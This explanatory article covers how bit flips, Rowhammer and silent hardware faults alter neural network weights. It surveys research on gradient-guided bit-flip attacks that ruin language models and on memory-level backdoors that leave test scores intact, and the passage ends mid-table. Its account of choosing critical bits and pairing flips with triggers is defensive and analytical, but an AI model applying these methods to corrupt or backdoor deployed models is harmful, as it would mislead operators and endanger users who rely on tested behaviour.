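# Bit flips and hardware faults that change neural networks in operation

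## How a model is stored and computed, and how hardware can change it

A bit flip occurs when a 0 changes to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, in a computer's memory or in the result of a calculation, without any instruction to make the change. Bit flips are as old as computers, and most do no harm. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, use a long list of stored numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. If bit flips change some of the weights, the same program can give different answers.

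Before releasing a neural network, developers measure its accuracy, and for large language models they often also check whether the model will help with dangerous requests. Those tests cover one set of weights on the developers' machines. Copies of the weights then run on other machines for months or years. An attacker can change what those machines store. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program accesses memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring memory it has no permission to write to. Errors also occur without an attacker, when a stray particle hits a chip or when a defective or worn chip miscalculates. If the hardware gives a wrong result without raising an error signal, engineers call this silent data corruption.

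### From the tested file to the arithmetic units

Training sets the weights. The computer runs the network on examples, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a great many times. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the state of the training. The released model is essentially the last checkpoint, stored as a file. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference.

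To start inference, a server copies the file from disk into its main memory and from there into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI. The H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory (NVIDIA, 2022). A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes, so operators spread large models over several GPUs.

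The L2 cache, the largest store on the H100 chip itself, holds 50 megabytes, less than a thousandth of what the memory beside the chip holds, so a large model's weights cannot stay close to the arithmetic units. For each new piece of text, the GPU fetches the weights again from memory, through the caches, into registers, which are tiny stores right next to the arithmetic units. These units multiply the weights by numbers derived from the input and add up the products. Tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers at once, do most of this arithmetic.

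How long an error lasts depends on where along this route it arises. A wrong bit in a cached copy disappears when the GPU overwrites that copy. A wrong bit in main GPU memory goes into every calculation that uses the weight until someone reloads the model. Before loading the model, operators can compare the file's checksum (a short number computed from its whole content) with the developer's, but this check can't detect errors that arise later in the memory copy.

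### Three cases

Hardware faults can affect a neural network in three ways that call for different tests and different remedies.

In case (a), a stored weight changes and stays changed until the model is reloaded, so every request sent to that copy of the model runs on the altered network. Rowhammer attacks produce this case. An arithmetic fault can also produce it if the server converts the weights to a more compact number format while loading them and the fault corrupts a conversion.

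In case (b), a computation goes wrong during inference but the weights stay intact, so the model may give a wrong answer and then a correct one. If the cause is a defective chip, reloading the model does not help, because the chip will keep making similar errors. Meta (2025), which runs one of the largest fleets of such machines, warns that a single fault of this kind can affect thousands of users.

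In case (c), a computation during training gives a wrong result, and the error enters the weights through the update. Large training runs use thousands of GPUs that exchange results at every step, so one GPU's error spreads to the others, and the next checkpoint saves the affected weights.

In cases (a) and (b), the fault arises after testing, so even perfect tests would miss it. In case (c), the finished weights already include any corruption when developers test them, so the results hold for that network. Problems arise when developers continue training after the tests, or when they infer a model's behavior from its training data and method without looking at the final weights.

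### Memory rows, charge leakage and Rowhammer

Both the server's main memory and the GPU's memory are DRAM. Servers and desktop computers use DDR, graphics cards and workstation GPUs use GDDR, and data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use HBM. These types differ in speed and packaging, but all of them store each bit as a small electric charge in a capacitor, with a transistor as its switch. Each capacitor and its transistor form a cell, and the cells sit in a grid. A wire called the wordline runs along each row. Raising its voltage opens the row by turning on every transistor in it. The charges then flow into a row buffer, which reads them and immediately writes them back at full strength. The memory must close the open row before opening another in the same bank, which is a section of the chip.

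The capacitors leak charge, and a cell left alone eventually loses so much that its value cannot be read. To prevent this, the memory controller refreshes every row on a fixed schedule by opening it and letting the row buffer restore its charge. It refreshes each row every 64 milliseconds in DDR3, the standard of the early 2010s, and every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, which many workstation GPUs use.

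This schedule assumes a normal rate of leakage. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that a program can raise that rate. When a row opens and closes many times rapidly, some cells in the rows beside it leak faster, and a few lose too much charge before their next refresh. The researchers tested 129 DDR3 modules from the three major manufacturers and flipped bits in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. In the most sensitive cases, 139,000 openings of a row were enough. A row can open and close about once every 50 nanoseconds, which allows more than a million openings between two refreshes, so an ordinary program could easily reach that number. In the worst module, up to one cell in 1,700 was susceptible.

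In a control experiment, Kim and colleagues read just as often from a row that stayed open, and no bits flipped. The flips therefore come from repeatedly opening and closing the row, which changes the voltage on its wordline. The researchers offered only hypotheses for how the disturbance reaches neighbouring cells, including that electromagnetic coupling partly opens those cells' switches.

Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chips that cells can disturb one another, and Intel had filed patents on "row hammer" by 2012. The flips described in the 2014 paper were a security problem because they landed in neighbouring rows, which can hold another program's data. Operating systems keep programs apart by controlling which addresses each may read and write. A program that only reads its own memory stays within these limits, but it can still change another program's data, which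 may include the weights of a neural network.

Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, built into memory chips since DDR4. A circuit in the chip samples which rows are opened unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh before they lose their charge. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the circuit can track only a limited number of rows, and that attackers have overwhelmed it with decoys.

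### Error-correcting codes

The other main defence of memory is the error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can repair or at least detect some errors. The usual type is SECDED ("single-error correction, double-error detection"), which can correct one wrong bit in a block of data and detect two.

The smallest textbook version protects four data bits with four check bits. The first seven positions are numbered 1 to 7, and the data bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The check bit in position 1 is set so that the number of ones across positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 is even. The check bit in position 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the one in position 4 for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. An eighth bit makes the number of ones even across the whole word. When the memory reads the word, a circuit counts the ones in each group again. If exactly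 one of the first seven bits has flipped, adding up the positions of the check bits whose groups are now odd gives the position of the wrong bit.

| Flipped positions | Groups that come out odd | Whole word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 and 4 (sum 6) | odd | The circuit flips position 6 back, and the data is right again |
| 3 and 6 | 1 and 4 (sum 5) | even | The circuit detects an error it cannot locate and reports it |
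| 2, 3 and 6 | 1, 2 and 4 (sum 7) | odd | The circuit "repairs" position 7, which was right, and four bits are now wrong |

When two bits flip, the count over the whole word stays even, so the hardware detects an error and can rule out a single flip. With three flips the count is odd again, and the pattern can look exactly like that of one flip somewhere else. The program then receives corrupted data while the hardware records a routine repair. The codes in real memory cover longer blocks, where a triple error sometimes points to a position that does not exist and the hardware catches it, but SECDED offers no guarantee beyond two flips. The extra storage it needs is modest. According to earlier analyses that Lin and colleagues cite, NVIDIA's GDDR6 workstation cards store 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data.

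An error that the hardware detects but cannot repair usually ends the program, because stopping is considered better than returning a wrong answer. On those workstation cards, it stops everything running on the GPU, which then needs a reset. On the A100 and H100 data-centre GPUs, the error affects only the application that encountered it, according to NVIDIA's guide to memory errors, and the GPU can replace a faulty row with a spare. By design, two flips in the same block therefore cause an outage for the operator. However, *GPUThor* is an attack on cards with ECC switched on.

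### Particles, defects and wear

Bits can flip without an attacker, and the causes differ in how long the fault lasts. A particle strike lasts only an instant. Cosmic rays produce high-energy neutrons in the atmosphere, which can disturb the charge in a cell or circuit when they hit a chip. The hardware is usually undamaged, and writing the correct value again removes the error. Engineers call this a soft error.

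SECDED deals well with soft errors as long as each strike flips only one bit per block, but some strikes flip more. For *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, NVIDIA's researchers put a GPU's HBM2 memory in a neutron beam and found that some strikes flipped several bits close together. The codes they designed for these patterns lower the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED. This comparison does not measure how often such a strike will hit a given server.

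A chip may leave the factory with a lasting defect that the manufacturer's tests missed, or with a weakness that becomes one after weeks or months of use. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in Facebook's data centres, where files kept going missing from a database. The machine's error logs showed no fault, and engineers needed a long search to trace the loss to one core of one processor. When computing the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, which is 156, this core returned 0 every time, though it correctly returned 142 for 1.1 to the power of 52. The software used this calculation to work out file sizes, so it treated the affected files as empty and skipped them.

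The fault was lasting, but it showed only with certain inputs. Many defects are even harder to detect because they also depend on temperature, voltage and clock speed, so the same program on the same defective chip may give the right answer nine times and a wrong one the tenth. They are also far more common than the older engineering literature suggests, since it focused on particle strikes. Meta puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, against one per million for soft errors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rate at Google, roughly 1,000 silently corrupting chips per million, with cases in every type of computing chip the company runs, including AI accelerators.

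The companies disagree somewhat about whether wear causes these faults. Mitra and colleagues attribute their cases to manufacturing defects, some of which emerge only in use. They do not think ordinary ageing explains the faults, because the chips fail long before the end of their expected lives. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Three quarters of the faults surfaced after the GPUs had gone into service, many of them around a year later, and the researchers attribute them to cumulative degradation under heavy electrical load. Both explanations are consistent with a latent weakness that emerges after a year of hard use, and 23 GPUs are too few to settle the question. On both accounts, a chip that passed every test on arrival can later begin to compute incorrectly.

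### Where the protections end

According to NVIDIA, SECDED covers the H100's HBM, L2 cache, L1 caches and registers. The links between GPUs detect transmission errors and resend the data. Nearly every place where a weight is stored on its way to the arithmetic units therefore has some protection.

Ordinary error-correcting codes (ECC) can check that the bits read from a memory match the bits written to it, but they cannot check whether a multiplier's product is right, because its output is supposed to differ from its inputs. The straightforward remedy is to do each calculation twice and compare the results, or three times and take the majority, which requires two or three times the computation. Aircraft and other safety-critical systems use this kind of redundancy, but commercial data centres generally do not. Some processors have partial checks in their arithmetic units that require less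 extra work, and Mitra and colleagues list alarms from such checks among the ways Google finds bad chips. Much of the remaining circuitry, including the logic that controls what the arithmetic units do and when, has no check that would reliably catch a wrong result.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), working mostly at NVIDIA, simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates, with ECC on its memory and caches. They forced single points in the circuitry to stay at 0 or at 1, as a permanent defect might. Many faults left the output unchanged. Of the rest, about 28,000 simulated runs hung or ended in a detected error, and about 25,000 finished normally with wrong results. The simulation covers only a small part of a GPU, and the researchers picked faults that their test programs could reach, so these numbers don't measure how often such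 errors happen in service. They do show that faults in the logic can cause many errors that ECC on the memories doesn't prevent. The ByteDance study supports this with evidence from real machines. Zheng and colleagues rule out ECC-protected memory as the source of the corruption they saw, and the defective GPUs' ECC error counts bore no relation to their wrong results.

Most software does not account for silent hardware faults. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner et al., 2021) describes the usual assumption that computers are "fail-stop", meaning that they either work or visibly break down. Someone who tests a neural network, releases it and relies on the test results makes this assumption and also assumes, usually without saying so, that the weights and arithmetic in use are the same as those tested.

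## Simulated bit flips: what one changed bit does to a network

Researchers usually study the effect of a changed weight by changing it in software. They load a trained network, flip one or more bits in its weights, run it on a test set and compare its score with the one from before the flip. No memory chip has to fail, so they can repeat the experiment thousands of times. The results depend heavily on the number format, which is how the computer represents each weight in bits.

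### What a flip does to one weight

A weight of 0.02 is an ordinary size in a neural network. Floating-point formats store numbers in a form of scientific notation that uses powers of two instead of ten, so 0.02 is written as 1.28 × 2⁻⁶. One bit holds the sign, several bits hold the exponent (here −6), and the rest, called the mantissa, hold the fraction (here .28).

The standard 16-bit format has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. It adds 15 to the exponent before storing it, so a weight of about 0.02, which has an exponent of −6, is stored with an exponent field of 9, or 01001 in binary. Flipping the leftmost of these five bits adds 16, which changes the field to 25 and the exponent to 10. The weight grows by a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, to 1,311.

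Many language models use bfloat16, which also has 16 bits but uses eight for the exponent and only seven for the mantissa. Its top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, so the same kind of flip multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. The older 32-bit format also has eight exponent bits, so the flip has the same effect there.

Operators often compress a model's weights to 8-bit integers to save memory. Each weight is then stored as a whole number from −128 to 127, which the program multiplies by a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 0.004, the weight 0.02 is stored as 5. The leftmost bit counts for −128, so flipping it changes the 5 to −123 and the weight to −0.492.

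| Format | Bits for 0.02 | Value as stored | Lowest bit flipped | Top exponent bit flipped (for the integer, its top bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 0 01001 0100011111 | 0.020004 | 0.019989 | 1,311 |
| bfloat16 | 0 01111001 0100100 | 0.020020 | 0.020142 | 6.8 × 10³⁶ |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.004 | 00000101 | 0.020 | 0.016 | −0.492 |

Most flips have effects closer to those in the fourth column than to those in the last. Even some exponent-bit flips are harmless. For example, the second exponent bit in the 16-bit example is already 1, and flipping it to 0 divides the weight by 256, which is almost the same as setting the weight to zero.

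Flipping the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight between 1 and 2 sets all its exponent bits to 1. The format reserves this pattern for infinity and for "not a number", an error value that makes any sum that includes it "not a number" too. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly gives the result for a 32-bit weight of 1.5 as about 3.1 × 10³⁸, when it is actually "not a number".

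The effect on the network also depends on the input the weight multiplies. Suppose a layer adds up 4,096 products, with weights of about 0.02 and inputs of about 1, some positive and some negative. The products mostly cancel, leaving a total that is typically around 1.3. If one weight becomes 1,311, the total grows to roughly a thousand times its usual size and is passed to the next layer. If the weight becomes −0.492 instead, the total moves by only about 0.5, which later layers can often absorb. But if the input to that weight happens to be 100, the total moves by about 51, so a flip in an 8-bit weight can do serious damage when the weight multiplies a large input.

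### Image classifiers with 32-bit weights

Engineers long believed that neural networks tolerate damage well. *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, 2020) traces this belief to a 1990 paper by Yann LeCun, which showed that one could remove 60% of a network's weights without hurting its performance. Later experiments with random errors supported the belief. In one, an image classifier lost at most 5% of its accuracy after random errors in 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights.

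But a bit flip can change a weight much more than removing it does, since removal only sets the weight to zero. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) tested 19 image classifiers with 32-bit weights, from small networks that read handwritten digits to large ones that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth, for example from 80% to below 72%.

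The researchers flipped every bit of every weight in the digit networks. Doing the same for VGG16, which has 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days, so for the large networks they sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the top exponent bit. They may therefore have missed some vulnerable weights.

In most of the networks, between 40 and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Every network also had at least one weight where a single bit flip destroyed over 90% of the network's accuracy. Hong and colleagues compared the directions of the flips in five networks, and all the damaging ones turned a 0 into a 1. A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent can only shrink a weight, and a sign flip changes it by only twice its size.

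The share of vulnerable weights was close to half because most of these networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative sums with zero. ReLU lets through the huge positive sum that a huge positive weight produces, but removes the negative sum that a huge negative weight usually produces. When the researchers swapped ReLU for a variant that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share in one digit-recognition network rose from 50% to 99%. A version that caps every value at 6 reduced the share in another network, AlexNet, from 47% to 3%. Both results fit the explanation that the damage comes from one enormous value that outweighs the others.

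Hong and colleagues also estimated the risk from a random bit flip. In VGG16, 42.1% of the sampled weights were vulnerable at the top exponent bit, one of the 32 bits in each weight, so a random flip has about a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage. At that rate, 2,600 random flips would almost certainly include several that do serious damage, so the earlier finding of graceful decline cannot hold for every number format and kind of error. In the digit networks, low-precision weights reduced the vulnerable share from about 50% to between 1 and 2%.

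### Ranking bits by their gradient

Flipping a bit in a low-precision weight can't produce an enormous value, so an attacker has to search for weights where a modest change does a lot of harm. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced a search method that most later work builds on.

The method uses the gradient, which training also uses. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the network's error (the loss) rises as the weight increases. For a small change in one weight,

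change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight.

Suppose the weight of 0.02 in the 8-bit example has a gradient of −0.1. Flipping its top bit changes the weight by −0.512, which raises the estimated loss by about 0.05. Flipping its lowest bit changes the weight by −0.004, which raises the estimated loss by 0.0004. If the gradient were +0.1, the same flips would lower the estimated loss, and an attacker would leave the weight alone. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients of all the weights, so the attacker doesn't have to try every flip.

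The formula also explains why a few bits matter much more than the rest, because few bits both change their weight by a large amount and belong to a weight with a large gradient. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it 128 times as much as flipping the lowest bit. Gradients also vary widely, because a weight's gradient grows with the inputs it multiplies and with how much its output affects later layers.

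The estimate is exact only for tiny changes, and flipping a top bit makes a large one. Rakin and colleagues therefore used it only to shortlist flips in each layer. They tried each shortlisted flip, measured the loss, kept the one flip in the whole network that raised the loss most, and repeated the search on the altered network.

In a test on ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights take up 93 million bits in total, flipping 13 bits chosen by the search cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. Flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. Thirteen is the median of five trials. A smaller set might exist, because the search keeps the best flip at each step without looking ahead.

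Random flips do much more damage to the 32-bit networks. Hong and colleagues estimated that a random flip in VGG16 has a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage. At that rate, a hundred random flips would do serious damage about three times in four. Rakin and colleagues broke the floating-point version of their network by flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly picked weight. Integer weights thus protect well against random flips but not against deliberately chosen ones.

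### Single flips in language models

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) tested whether a single weight matters less in language models, which have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights as ResNet-18. The seven models tested came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1.7 to 14 billion weights.

The researchers made the attack harder by allowing only flips that kept a weight within the range of the other weights in its layer. Flipping a top exponent bit often produces values so extreme that the program stops with a numerical error, and anyone who checks the weights can spot the outlier. In a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, a single flip can move a weight of 0.02 no further than 0.32, by changing one of the lower exponent bits. The researchers ranked the weights by gradient times the largest change allowed, then tried the 100 best candidates on the model.

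Before the attack, the bfloat16 models scored 53 to 77% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 83 to 96% on a test that asks whether a film review is positive or negative. One flip brought every model to 0% on both tests. When the attack could change only 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the other cases took three, five and seven flips. But compressed models usually keep a few small sets of weights in floating point. When Guo and colleagues let the attack change those too, one flip was enough in all 14 cases.

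A score of 0% is worse than guessing, which would give 25% on MMLU. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so the models had probably stopped producing usable answers. Guo and colleagues then used flips they had found with MMLU to test the damaged models on other material. Two models fell to 0% on school mathematics problems but still scored 32% and 41% on simple science questions, which is better than guessing, so some ability seems to have survived.

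Each figure is the best of three runs of only 100 questions. One undamaged 8-bit model scored 63% on MMLU in one set of runs and 73% in another. Noise of that size can't explain a fall from 70% to zero, but it makes small differences between models unreliable.

Between 7 and 62 of the 100 candidate bits could each, when flipped alone, make a bfloat16 model score worse than guessing. Larger models did not have fewer of these bits. On MMLU, the Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights had 15 and the one with 14 billion had 40. The search tried only 100 candidates each time, so the true numbers could be much higher. It took about 18 minutes for the largest model on one data-centre GPU.

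Guo and colleagues also compared their attack with earlier ones. In a previous study, a Qwen model still scored 94% on the film reviews after 500 flips restricted to sign bits. Their method reduced the same model's score to 0% with one flip. Each of the 500 flips changed a weight by only twice its own size, which suggests that the number of flips matters much less than where they occur and how much they change the weights.

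Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that flipping a single bit in a .gguf model file could make the model give false answers, reason badly or produce harmful text. People often use this format to run compressed language models on their own machines. Mean accuracy fell to 0.052 for the bits the researchers chose to cause harmful text, compared with 0.573 for 15 random bits. Flips in the parts of the file that describe its layout stopped the model from working.

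These numbers may be unreliable. Yan and colleagues describe a test of single flips but write that each group underwent "500-bit flip units", so it is unclear how many bits they changed in each trial. They attribute the worst loss of reasoning to the output layer in their text but to a different part of the network in their table. They report that 91% of the outputs in the harmful group got past the model's safety training. But that group's accuracy was close to zero, and AI agents judged the outputs, so it is hard to tell whether the model had turned harmful or broken down. The paper adds little to the stronger evidence from Guo and colleagues that single flips can ruin a language model.

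Yan and colleagues also found that larger models hold up better when many bits flip. After 5,000 flips, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 0.048 and one with 70 billion scored 0.584. This need not conflict with the finding that larger models are no safer, because the same number of flips damages a much smaller share of a larger model. That helps if the flips are scattered, but not if an attacker has picked a single critical bit.

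### An attack without the victim's weights

All the methods so far need the exact weights of the model under attack. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but companies keep the weights of many other models secret. Computing gradients also takes a lot of memory, about 68 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to attack models without using their exact weights or computing gradients. They assume the attacker knows only the victim's architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect) and can download a public model with the same architecture.

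Their idea relies on a known property of language models, that most of the numbers passed from layer to layer are moderate but a few are extremely large. The researchers looked for the layer where the spread of these numbers changes most, and within it for large weights that multiply large inputs. This search is a rough substitute for the gradient and needs only an ordinary run of the model. A flip does the most harm where the inputs are unusually large, as in the worked example, where an input of 100 turned a modest change into a large one.

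The six models tested had 7 to 13 billion weights. At 8 bits per weight, between 1 and 16 flips were enough to ruin them. The table gives MMLU results and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, for four models at 4 bits per weight. A perplexity of 14 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely next words.

| Model (4-bit weights) | Flips | Perplexity before and after | MMLU before and after |
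|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1 | 13.8 → 665 | 39.5% → 23.5% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 3 | 16.9 → 236,807 | 41.4% → 24.7% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 12 | 11.4 → 4,074 | 50.1% → 23.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 24 | 13.8 → 139 | 56.9% → 22.9% |

Almalky and colleagues found these bits using one set of simple science questions, and flipping the same bits ruined the models on every other test. They found nearly the same weights when they used three other public datasets. In Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, their method identified the second layer. Guo and colleagues, who used gradients and a newer Llama model, also found a cluster of critical bits in the second layer. Because two different methods found weak spots in the same part of these networks, the weak spots are more likely to be real features of the models.

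The claim that an attacker doesn't need the victim's weights is less well supported. It matters most for companies that train a public model further on private data and keep the result secret. Almalky and colleagues expect the weak spots to survive this further training, but they attack only public models.

Some older evidence supports them. Hong and colleagues took two public image classifiers, kept their early layers fixed and retrained the rest to recognise traffic signs or flowers. All the vulnerable weights in the fixed layers were still vulnerable in the new networks, as were more than half of those in the retrained layers. This may not hold for a model trained from scratch, since its largest values could appear in other places.

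### Answers that do not end

An attacker may prefer to leave a model working but make it more expensive to run. The Groundhog study, the source of the slip about 1.5, examines this kind of attack on mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their layers into small sub-networks called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a router picks only a few experts to run. A language model ends its answer by producing an end token.

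Lin and colleagues found that some experts run far more often when the model produces the end token than at other times. For each of these experts, they flipped three bits in the router's weights so that the router would pick it less often. If the attack works, the model keeps generating text until it reaches a limit, and a customer who pays by the token gets a larger bill.

The researchers simulated the flips on four models. They tried a narrow attack on a few experts in one layer and a wider one across the whole model. The table gives results for the wider attack, with output limited to 1,024 tokens. Accuracy is the share of news articles sorted correctly by topic.

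| Model | Experts attacked | Longer output, news sorting | Longer output, dialogue summaries | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 37 | +2,510% | +2,920% | 84% → 80% |
| Phi-3.5 | 16 | +131% | +222% | 86% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 40 | +46,400% | +3,040% | 81% → 16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 | +556% | +177% | 80% → 79% |

The percentages for news sorting are enormous partly because the right answer is only a word or two. A three-token answer that runs to the limit has grown by about 34,000%. The summaries are a better guide to what a customer might see. The average increase of 5,912% in the study's abstract comes from switching the experts off directly in software, not from bit flips.

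Only Mixtral and GPT-OSS-20B come close to the stated goal of much longer answers at similar quality, and the quality of their summaries still dropped. DeepSeek-V2-Lite wrote gibberish. GPT-OSS-20B's results after the bit flips match, to the last digit, its results with the experts switched off. This is possible if the flips removed the experts completely, because the researchers had the models always choose the most likely next token, so identical networks would give identical answers.

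As a control, Lin and colleagues switched off 50 experts at random. This changed the length of GPT-OSS-20B's answers by 12% at most, which suggests that the choice of experts matters a lot in that model. But in Mixtral, switching off random experts also made the news answers 685% longer. Mixtral has only 256 experts, so removing any 50 does heavy damage, and some of the increase in its answer length may have little to do with the ability to end answers.

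### Random flips and the limits of simulation

Almalky and colleagues write that random flips do not disrupt language models, which is plausible for the 8-bit and 4-bit weights they tested but can't hold in general for bfloat16. Nearly all weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0. About 6% of random flips would hit that bit, which is one of 16, and make the weight enormous. Guo and colleagues note that such flips often end in a numerical error, which at least makes the fault visible.

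A random flip is very unlikely to hit a bit that a careful attacker would choose. The Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights has about 237 billion bits in bfloat16, and Guo and colleagues found 40 that could each ruin its MMLU score while keeping the changed weight within the normal range. A random flip has about a one in six billion chance of hitting one of these 40. The model surely has more such bits than the search found, but even a thousand times as many would only raise the chance to about one in six million. Experiments with chosen flips are therefore almost no help in estimating how often accidents will damage a model, and little can be learned about what an attacker could do from experiments with random flips.

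The simulated attacks also assume that an attacker can flip any bit. In real DRAM, only some cells flip under Rowhammer, often in only one direction, and the right weight has to be stored in one of them. With SECDED ECC switched on, single-flip attacks, the most striking results in this literature, would have no effect on the model. Lin and colleagues list the lack of a hardware demonstration as a limitation of their study.

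In most of these experiments the network fails so badly that its users would soon notice, and the operator could reload the weights. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed needs flips that don't change the network's answers to ordinary inputs. Such flips could, for instance, plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

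## Chosen bit flips that leave test scores intact

An image classifier with a backdoor might read road signs as accurately as before, but classify any sign with a certain sticker, called the trigger, as a 90 km/h limit. Attackers can plant a backdoor during training by adding doctored examples to the data, and developers can look for that before release. A backdoor made by flipping bits, however, exists only in the memory of the machine running the model. The file on disk is unchanged, so an inspector who loads a fresh copy won't find the backdoor.

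### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the altered network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the network assigns to the class the attacker chose.

Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten classes and correctly classifies 9,200 of 10,000 test images, 1,000 from each class. After the attack it classifies 9,190 correctly, so its clean accuracy falls from 92.0% to 91.9%. Someone then adds the trigger to the 9,000 test images that don't show a bird, and the network classifies every one as a bird, so the attack success rate is 100%. The ordinary test doesn't detect this because none of its images contains the trigger. Even if one did, the score would drop by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

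A high attack success rate doesn't prove that the bit flips were responsible, so the fair comparison is with the success rate of the trigger alone on the unaltered network. Researchers usually optimise the trigger to push the network towards one class, and a strong enough pattern can fool an undamaged network too. If the count includes images that already belong to the chosen class, the success rate for a ten-class network also starts at about 10% before any attack.

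### From planned flips to possible ones

Rakin, He and Fan, who introduced the gradient search for damaging bits, followed it in 2020 with Targeted Bit Trojan, an early method for putting a backdoor into a trained network by flipping bits, which they tested with simulated flips. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) re-ran the method on ResNet-20, a small classifier with 2.2 million bits of 8-bit weights, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. With 44 flips, clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 86.6% and the attack success rate reached 95.4%.

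Tol and colleagues then worked out how many of those flips real memory could produce. Operating systems allocate memory in pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. To flip a particular bit, an attacker needs that part of the model to be stored in a page with a weak cell, one that Rowhammer can flip, at that bit's exact position.

The researchers put the number of weak cells at 34 per page, so the chance that a given page has one in the right position is 34 in 32,768, or about 1 in 960. A 128-megabyte stretch of memory contains 32,768 pages, so about 34 of them should have one. If the attacker needs two particular bits in the same page, only about one page in a million is suitable, and the chance of finding one in the same stretch is 3%. For three bits, the chance is 3 in 100,000. These estimates overstate the attacker's chances because they count all weak cells, although each cell flips only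 from 0 to 1 or only from 1 to 0 and the attacker needs one that flips in the right direction.

All 44 bit flips in Targeted Bit Trojan were in the last layer of ResNet-20, and that layer fits in a single memory page. Only one of the flips was physically possible, and with that flip alone the attack success rate was 4.7%.

Tol and colleagues' method instead spreads the flips over the network, with at most one per memory page, and adjusts the trigger and the flips together. The table compares the results for all the planned flips with the results for only those that their map of weak cells allowed.

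| Network and data | Accuracy before | Flips | Clean accuracy, planned → possible | Attack success, planned → possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 10 | 91.2% → 89.0% | 94.6% → 92.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 99 | 93.0% → 90.7% | 95.3% → 93.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 1,475 | 70.6% → 68.9% | 98.2% → 96.2% |

The researchers report that they carried out the ResNet-20 attack with Rowhammer on real memory, which made it the first physical backdoor of this kind. The ResNet-50 attack, on a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, lowers accuracy by seven points, a drop that anyone who repeated the test on the running copy would notice.

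Hammering a page also flipped about four unplanned bits. In ResNet-20, the ten planned flips alone lowered accuracy by half a point, and it fell another 2.2 points when the attack was carried out in memory, presumably because of the stray flips. Tol and colleagues nevertheless write that such flips have very little effect on 8-bit weights.

### A backdoor from one flip

If two flips in one page are hard to arrange, an attack that needs only one flip in the whole network would be far more practical. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) claim in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* to have found such an attack for networks with 32-bit weights.

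The last layer of an image classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the earlier layers derive from the image. Li and colleagues change one of these weights from a value below 1 to a value between 1 and 2. They then design a faint trigger pattern that makes the feature multiplied by that weight unusually large. They don't flip the top exponent bit, because that would make the weight enormous and disrupt the classifier's answers for images without the trigger as well.

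In their example, one flip turns a weight of 0.75 into 1.5. Suppose this weight links a feature to the class "90 km/h", and the same feature has a weight of 0.6 for the class "stop". For a picture of a stop sign, the other features add 8 to the stop score and 3 to the 90 km/h score.

| Picture of a stop sign | Feature | Stop score | 90 km/h score before the flip | 90 km/h score after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
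| Without trigger | 0.1 | 8.06 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
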